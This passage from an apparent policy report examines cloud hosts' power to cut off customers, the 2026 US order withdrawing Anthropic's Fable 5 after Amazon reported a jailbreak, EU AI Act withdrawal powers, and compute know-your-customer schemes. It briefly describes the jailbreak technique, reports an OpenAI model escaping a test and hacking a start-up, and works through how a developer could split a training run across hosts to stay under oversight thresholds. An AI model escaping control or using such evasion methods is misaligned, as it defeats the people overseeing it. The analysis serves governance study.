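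Microsoft had already investigated once. The Associated Press had published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Azure in February, as The New Arab noted, and Microsoft's employees had raised concerns. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It cautioned that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The recordings, however, were on Microsoft's own cloud.

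Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protests at its headquarters grew that month. Police arrested 25 people in eight days, and seven demonstrators barricaded themselves in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*.

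Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. The investigators used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Those records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

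Both reviews relied on Microsoft's staff and records but reached opposite conclusions. The simplest explanation is that the second team knew what to look for, because The Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a location. Headquarters may also not have been told everything it should have been in the spring. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew.

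The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. It appears to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also says, citing various accounts, that the unit withdrew its data before the disconnection. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did not damage the military's operational capabilities. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the unit had seven weeks to copy its files.

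Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer for other services. In June 2026, Microsoft said in its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it had given the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the rules. Microsoft also promised better checks before it signs national security contracts. These checks could help with a problem that Microsoft can't easily see once a customer is using its services.

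### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of the company. Within ten days, Microsoft stopped its services to Nayara, in a dispute unrelated to how Nayara used Microsoft's software.

Nayara said on 28 July that Microsoft was blocking its access to its own data and tools, although it had fully paid for its licences (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction. The court issued notice of the case that day. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services, which included email and Teams, its software for meetings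 and messages. The court closed the case but allowed Nayara to come back if the problem recurred (WorldECR, 2025). Because Microsoft restored the services, the court seems not to have had to decide whether the suspension was lawful.

The cut-off probably did Nayara limited harm. Its refinery was running below capacity at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners' reluctance to work with the company.

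Microsoft didn't explain why it restored Nayara's services. In a statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), it said it was talking to the European Union about "service continuity" for Nayara. The EU hadn't lifted the sanctions. Microsoft may have read them too broadly at first, or it may have decided that losing a case in India was the bigger risk.

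### The prosecutor's email

A fourth case is often cited alongside these, but the facts are in dispute. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. In a statement that month, Microsoft said that at no point did it "cease or suspend its services to the ICC", and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

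That wording does not specify who disconnected Khan. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive told a British parliamentary committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, but it still maintains that the court decided who had access. It is hard to learn much from the case about how hosts behave without knowing who closed the account.

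### How the three cut-offs compare

| | Parler | Unit 8200 | Nayara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | People who reported violent posts to AWS | Journalists, then Microsoft's staff and investors | The European Union, by imposing sanctions |
| How fast the host acted | Four days after the riot, with about a day's notice | Seven weeks after The Guardian's report | Within ten days of the sanctions |
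| What the customer did | Sued, and failed to get its service restored | Copied its data | Sued, and had its service back in two days |
| Whether it moved elsewhere | Yes, after about five weeks offline | Reportedly, before the cut-off | Microsoft restored its service first |

The hosts don't appear to have found any of these problems through their own monitoring. AWS could act quickly on Parler because anyone could read the posts. Microsoft needed much longer to establish what Unit 8200 was doing, since the best evidence was in files it had promised customers not to open.

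Nayara and Parler both sued, but only Nayara got its service back. Parler had admitted breaking its host's rules, while Nayara hadn't broken any. Nayara was also important to India's fuel supply, which may have made Microsoft more willing to settle the matter quickly. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. All three also became public, so they don't show how often hosts get what they want with a private warning.

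### What carries over to a large AI lab

A host that rents machines to a lab would probably also learn of a dangerous model from someone else. If the model is on sale, outside researchers can test it and publish what they find, much as anyone could read Parler. A model used only inside the lab is more like Unit 8200's archive. The host would see the bill and how active the machines were, but might need a lab employee to tell it what the machines were running. On a model platform such as Bedrock, the host has more information because it checks some of the prompts itself.

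The Parler ruling shows that a court may not restore service quickly, even to a customer that says it is about to go out of business. Parler waited ten days for its first ruling, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned roughly $1.3 billion every ten days. But a large lab would have a stronger case than Parler, because it has probably negotiated a better contract and could point to its systems for blocking misuse. Parler had to admit that it was far behind on this.

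A large AI lab could probably expect treatment closer to what Microsoft gave the Israeli defence ministry than to what AWS gave Parler. Microsoft wanted to keep the ministry as a customer, so it investigated first, heard the ministry's side and stopped only some of its services. AWS dropped Parler quickly, but Amazon lost very little by dropping a small social network. That speed is a poor guide to how AWS would treat Anthropic, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

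A host may find it harder to cut off a lab only partially, though. Microsoft could disable the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions and leave its cybersecurity services running. A host could likewise remove one model from its own platform. But a lab that rents a hall of machines may run several models on them and move each model between machines, so the host would need the lab's help to stop only the dangerous one.

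Unit 8200's quick move is only a partial guide to what an AI lab could do, because the unit mainly needed somewhere to put its files. A model's files are much smaller. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, one four-thousandth of the reported size of the unit's archive. A lab with a few days' warning could easily copy its weights out, if it didn't already have copies elsewhere. But it would then need thousands of suitable chips to serve its customers, and those are much harder to find at short notice than storage. Even Parler, which ran on ordinary web servers, took five weeks to get back online.

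A slow, public review might therefore fail to stop a dangerous model. The lab would be short of capacity, but it could move the weights to another host during the review and keep serving its most valuable customers there. A sudden cut-off would work better, though the host would have to act before it finished checking whether the allegation was true.

A host that cuts off one important customer may also alarm the others. Berger warns that if companies often do what Microsoft did, security agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. AI labs could react the same way, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun to lease their own sites.

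## Can a government act through the host?

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, about a day after Amazon told officials about a flaw in one of them. The order went to Anthropic, which then asked Amazon to cut off its customers' access. The Commerce Department might have been able to send the same order directly to Amazon, but only under a reading of export law that no court seems to have tested.

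### From the warning to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

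That week Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

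It isn't clear how deliberate this was. Nolan's sources, who are familiar with Amazon, say the White House call was already scheduled and was about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), however, reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

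Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

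Anthropic went beyond what the letter required and switched the models off for Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the order took effect at once. At 9.26 p.m., about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a page from a service that tracks outages, preserves the text. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable.

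Amazon was involved at the start, when Jassy's warning helped prompt Commerce's order, and at the end, when AWS's engineers carried out the last step on Bedrock. Anthropic chose how to obey the order. AWS seems to have received no order of its own, but Anthropic couldn't have complied without AWS's help. If AWS had refused, Anthropic would have faced penalties for access it had no technical means of stopping.

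Jassy had influence in this case because he could discuss the flaw with the treasury secretary that day, which few customers could have done. He didn't need anything Amazon could see as a host. His researchers were testing a model that was on sale to the public, and any skilled customer might have found the same flaw.

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that engineers at a Japanese reseller got an answer from Fable through Bedrock just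 before 3 a.m. Eastern on 1 July, although two other ways of reaching it there still failed.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

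The government published no technical case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the fullest public one, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. An official also said that other companies' models didn't reach Mythos's level. That explains why Commerce singled out Anthropic, but it doesn't address the finding that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

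Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

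The evidence about the flaw itself favours Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied nearly all of it. The government had a better argument about flaws nobody had found yet. Fable is Mythos with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated all of them would have given the public an exceptionally good hacking tool. Officials who had just heard that one safeguard had failed within days might reasonably have wanted time to test the rest. That would justify a short pause for everyone, but it doesn't explain a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily as a foreign one.

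Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, which gives the hosts a part in judging the next flaw. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first. It might score high on ease of use, because the request was so simple. The companies have not yet decided how to combine the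 scores, and a scale that gave more weight to ease of use would have made the June order look more reasonable.

### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a specified activity. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not publish the letter. Commerce has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never sent one this broad.

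Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions cited in the letter. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The rule also covered Canadians and Danes, so the second provision is an awkward basis for it.

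A more basic objection is that using Fable from abroad may not involve an export. A user in Toronto sends a question and receives text, while the weights stay on the server. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the department's website. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

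For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on the meaning of "release". The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An Anthropic engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an ordinary user does, because the user never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release.

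Commerce could reply that a model's answers give away some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

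Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a single answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might count as technology, and sending it abroad might count as an export. This theory would support an order to block such answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, a factual point the two sides disputed.

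Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for managing legal cases, had been building Fable into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argues in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Export Control Reform Act shields Commerce from the kind of lawsuit that people normally bring against federal agencies, so Legion has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or broke the Constitution.

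Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That gave Legion what it most wanted and probably made *Legion LegalTech v. United States* moot, unless the court thinks Commerce is likely to impose similar controls again. The court does not seem to have ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

### Could the letter have gone to Amazon?

Section 744.22 lets Commerce inform "a person" that it needs a licence. That term includes companies and isn't limited to the one that built the model. Mayer Brown warns that any firm offering AI products through the cloud could face the same treatment if Commerce extends its reasoning. Whether the host is the exporter matters more, and that depends on how it provides the model.

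AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, so if an answer to a user in Toronto is an export, AWS is arguably the exporter, and Commerce could have written to it directly. A company that only rents machines to Anthropic is harder to call the exporter, because Anthropic's software answers the requests. Commerce might instead use section 744.6, which lets it require licences for services that help certain foreign military intelligence agencies, even if nothing leaves the country. It would still have to connect the host's work to one of those agencies.

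AWS may also have exported the model in a way that doesn't depend on how the law treats remote use. Classmethod's engineers found that on 10 June Bedrock listed Fable in two regions, one in Virginia and one in Sweden. The listing doesn't prove where the weights were. But if AWS put a working copy on machines in Sweden, it sent the model itself abroad, and Commerce had a fairly conventional reason to write to AWS.

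In June, a letter to AWS alone would have removed Fable from Bedrock but left it available on Anthropic's own website, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Commerce would have had to write to each seller and to the owners of the machines that Anthropic rents, who might have had to shut down other Claude models along with Fable. Writing to Anthropic was simpler, as long as it was going to obey.

Letters to hosts would be more useful against a lab that refused an order, or a foreign lab that rented American machines, and they would be easier to keep secret. Anthropic announced its order within hours and published its objections. If Commerce had written only to AWS, and AWS had kept it confidential, customers might have seen a model disappear without learning that the government was responsible, and Legion wouldn't have known whom to sue.

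The government may not need to send a letter if companies comply with its requests. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person told Axios after the order to Anthropic. AWS's standard terms would allow it to comply with such a request.

The Constitution places some limits on informal government pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The gun-rights group had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The same rule would apply to an official who pressured AWS to drop Anthropic because of its political views. If the official cited a security flaw instead, the request would be much harder to challenge, even if the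 official also disliked Anthropic's politics.

Congress may create a clearer power. In July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's hosts

Three months before the export order, the Pentagon nearly separated Anthropic from its hosts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The law allowing such designations is aimed at suppliers that an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

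According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ban as first announced forbade all defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of its machines.

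The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. The hosts quickly adopted a similar reading. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Department of War, according to a statement to CNN carried by KQ2. Google said it understood that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, in a statement quoted in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon took the same position, and The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* notes that Amazon kept Claude even in GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work.

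Amazon also said it was helping customers move their Department of War work from Claude to "alternatives running on AWS", in a statement reproduced by Spiegelstuff (2026). Anthropic lost that work, but Amazon could keep its share by hosting a different model.

The designation's effect on Anthropic therefore depended heavily on how the hosts' lawyers read it. More cautious lawyers might have had their companies drop Claude altogether until the courts ruled, which would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. All three companies had money at stake in Anthropic, which gave them good reason to prefer the narrow reading.

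The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and called the government's record of reasons "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

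The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. At the hearing in May, Katsas said a model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

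This reasoning has no obvious limit, because every developer influences its models through training and later updates. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. A host that runs a model platform can also withhold a model or filter its answers, so the Pentagon could make the same argument about Amazon.

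The ruling is also hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Commerce wanted Anthropic to withdraw a model already in use and then fix its safeguards. Anthropic could do so only because it still had influence over the model after release, the same ability the Pentagon treats as a risk. A developer without that influence would be safer by the Pentagon's standard but couldn't help Commerce in an emergency.

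Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

### What the European Union can order

European customers also lost Fable in June, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. The EU has its own withdrawal power, which, unlike the American one, was written for AI models. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

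| | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | The Pentagon's designation | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | The model's provider |
| What it restricts | Access by foreign nationals anywhere | Use of Claude in Pentagon work | The model's availability in the EU |
| Warning | 90 minutes, by an Anthropic source's account | Five days between the announcement and the formal notice | Normally at least ten working days |
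| The hosts' part | AWS revoked access when Anthropic asked | Kept Claude for other customers | Would remove the model if the provider asked |

The European procedure is slower because the Commission normally has to hear the provider first. The Commission can test the model itself and, if necessary, demand access to the source code. It can also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer to reduce the risk and the Commission may make that offer binding. Anthropic's negotiations with Commerce in June were similar, but took place when the models were already unavailable. The Commission can shorten the ten days in an urgent case, so a dangerous model wouldn't necessarily stay on sale while the provider prepared its reply.

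The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Claude that is Anthropic, even when the customer buys it from Amazon. Amazon is the provider only of its own models, and Google is the provider of Gemini. A host could become the provider of another company's model by retraining it heavily. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

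Separate rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Under Article 79, national authorities can order any "operator" to withdraw a system that presents a risk, and operators include distributors as well as providers. An authority could use this power against Microsoft's Copilot, for example, regardless of which lab made the model inside it. But a company does not become an operator just by renting out the machines that a system runs on.

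An order under Article 93 would probably be easier to carry out than Lutnick's, because it would depend on where a model is sold rather than who uses it. Hosts already sort their services by region. Anthropic could ask AWS to stop offering Fable to European customers and leave it running for Americans, although some Europeans would no doubt find a way to connect through the United States. The Commission would have more trouble with a foreign lab that had little business in Europe and refused to pay the fine. Article 93 wouldn't let the Commission order AWS to block that lab's model, so it would need another law that did.

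## Would know-your-customer rules for computing power help?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are, and sometimes what they are doing, before and while serving them. Banks have followed such rules for decades to make money laundering harder. Since 2021, American officials and researchers have tried to extend them to companies that rent out computing power, partly so the government can learn who is training powerful AI models. The rules would help most with unknown developers and would add little to what Amazon or Google already knows about Anthropic.

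### How the 2023 scheme would work

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but in 2023 nothing stopped them from renting the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, saw an opportunity in this loophole. A government can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad, but a host can cut off a rented one at any time, and it always knows how much its customer is using. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

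1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. The government would review the figure regularly.
2. Each host keeps a running count for its large customers. Hosts bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), which they can convert into operations. The count sets off warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
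3. The host checks the customer's identity before it reaches the threshold. It asks for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and details of anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. It checks the answers against government registers and asks what the computing is for. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing these checks loses access.
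4. The host compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government and reports any match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing than the leading models need.
5. The host watches for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a model but seems to be training one.
6. The government can order the host to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules, and can fine hosts that don't comply.

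The last warning sign in step 4 would also describe a respectable lab preparing its biggest model yet, so some reports would be about companies the government already knew well. The power in step 6 applies only to customers that violate the scheme, for example by lying about their owners. It would not cover a lab that answered every question truthfully and then trained a dangerous model. Egan and Heim suggest that hosts could also check whether a lab follows safe development practices, but only if the government first made those practices compulsory.

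### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024. They compare hosts to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. They give hosts four roles. As a securer, a host protects a lab's weights from theft. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether what they report about their models is true. As an enforcer, it limits or refuses service to customers that break the rules.

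A cloud provider's roles as securer and verifier can conflict. When it uses confidential computing to lock its own staff out of a lab's machines, it secures the lab's work better but has less information for verifying what the lab does. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will eventually let a lab prove particular facts about its work, such as which safety tests it ran, without revealing anything else, but they say this still needs research.

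### What usage records reveal

Heim and colleagues argue that a host can probably use information it already has to work out how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. The amount comes from the bill. The type of job is harder to establish, but training and inference use the machines differently. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates, so the network between them is busy for weeks. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a request alone, and demand rises and falls with users' waking hours. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the type of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are connected, and they recommend research on network traffic.

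Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a host to tell training from inference. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is adjusted according to its results. The model has to produce enormous numbers of trial answers, and producing them is inference. A host could therefore mistake part of a training run for a busy chatbot's workload.

The total computing billed to a customer can also be misleading. Egan and Heim note that developers repeat and refine their work, so a project may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A cloud provider that counted 2 × 10²⁶ operations (a 2 followed by 26 zeros) might have hosted one large training run, several smaller ones, or a year of answering users' questions.

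A lab's own records could show how it uses the computing power it rents. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and type of work for every job, then publish how much of their computing goes to making models more capable. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Cloud providers' bills would help check the log, since its chip-hours should add up to what the lab rented.

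### How to hide a training run

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work because it often has to wait for data. It then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

With 20,000 chips, the run takes about 3,470 hours, or 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a single provider hosting the whole run would get the warning for reaching 50% of the threshold after 72 days and the warning for 80% after 116 days.

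The host may not know that the chips are working at 40% of capacity. If it assumed 100%, it would count 10²⁶ operations after 58 days, when the true figure was 4 × 10²⁵. A cautious host would therefore check some customers whose actual use was well below the threshold.

Now suppose the developer divides the same run equally among four hosts.

| Plan | Chips at each host | Days at each host | Operations each host counts | Warnings |
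|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 20,000 | 145 | 10²⁶ | At 50% and 80% |
| Four hosts at the same time | 5,000 | 145 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Four hosts in turn | 20,000 | 36 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None |

Using four hosts at the same time is awkward because the chips have to exchange updates over the much slower connections between data centres. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer a single large cluster for this reason. Using the hosts in turn avoids the problem. The developer trains for 36 days at the first host, saves the unfinished model, copies the files to the second host and continues training there. Developers already save such copies regularly in case a machine fails.

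Someone who added up the four hosts' records would get 10²⁶ again, but only if they recognised that the four customers were the same developer, which might have rented through four shell companies. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, so that few would be hard to classify. That may be true of honest customers, but a developer that splits its run is trying to look like a smaller one.

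The third plan would still attract attention. A new customer would be asking each host for 20,000 chips for 36 days, at a price of about $35 million. Customers usually have to negotiate an order that large with sales staff, who want to know whether the customer can pay. A rule requiring checks on any customer renting, say, 5,000 chips at once would catch all three plans on the first day, without counting operations.

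### What happened to the laws

The US government and California have tried several versions of these rules. Most of them either never took effect or lapsed.

| Measure | What it would have hosts do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Verify the identity of foreign customers | Apparently still in place, but without the detailed rule it called for |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Also report foreign customers that train large AI models | Revoked in January 2025 |
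| Commerce Department's proposed rule (January 2024) | Carry out both orders | Apparently never made final |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Check any customer renting enough computing to train a very large model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Ask some foreign customers whether they will export a trained model | Unenforced since May 2025; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
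| Remote Access Security Act | Get a licence for some remote use of chips, if Commerce requires one | Passed by the House of Representatives; apparently not law |
| Commerce's rule on remote access (November 2026) | Get a licence before using advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

President Trump signed the 2021 order because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's 2023 order extended the policy to AI training. Under the rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024, cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report training runs for models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have restricted accounts held by particular people or from particular countries.

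These measures would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to keep records on domestic customers as well, so that the government could spot dangerous projects in the United States.

SB 1047 would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer that used enough computing to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, and to ask whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request. But the bill only covered clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. The owner of a cluster with 20,000 of those chips would have had none of these duties, although a customer could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations there in under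 five months.

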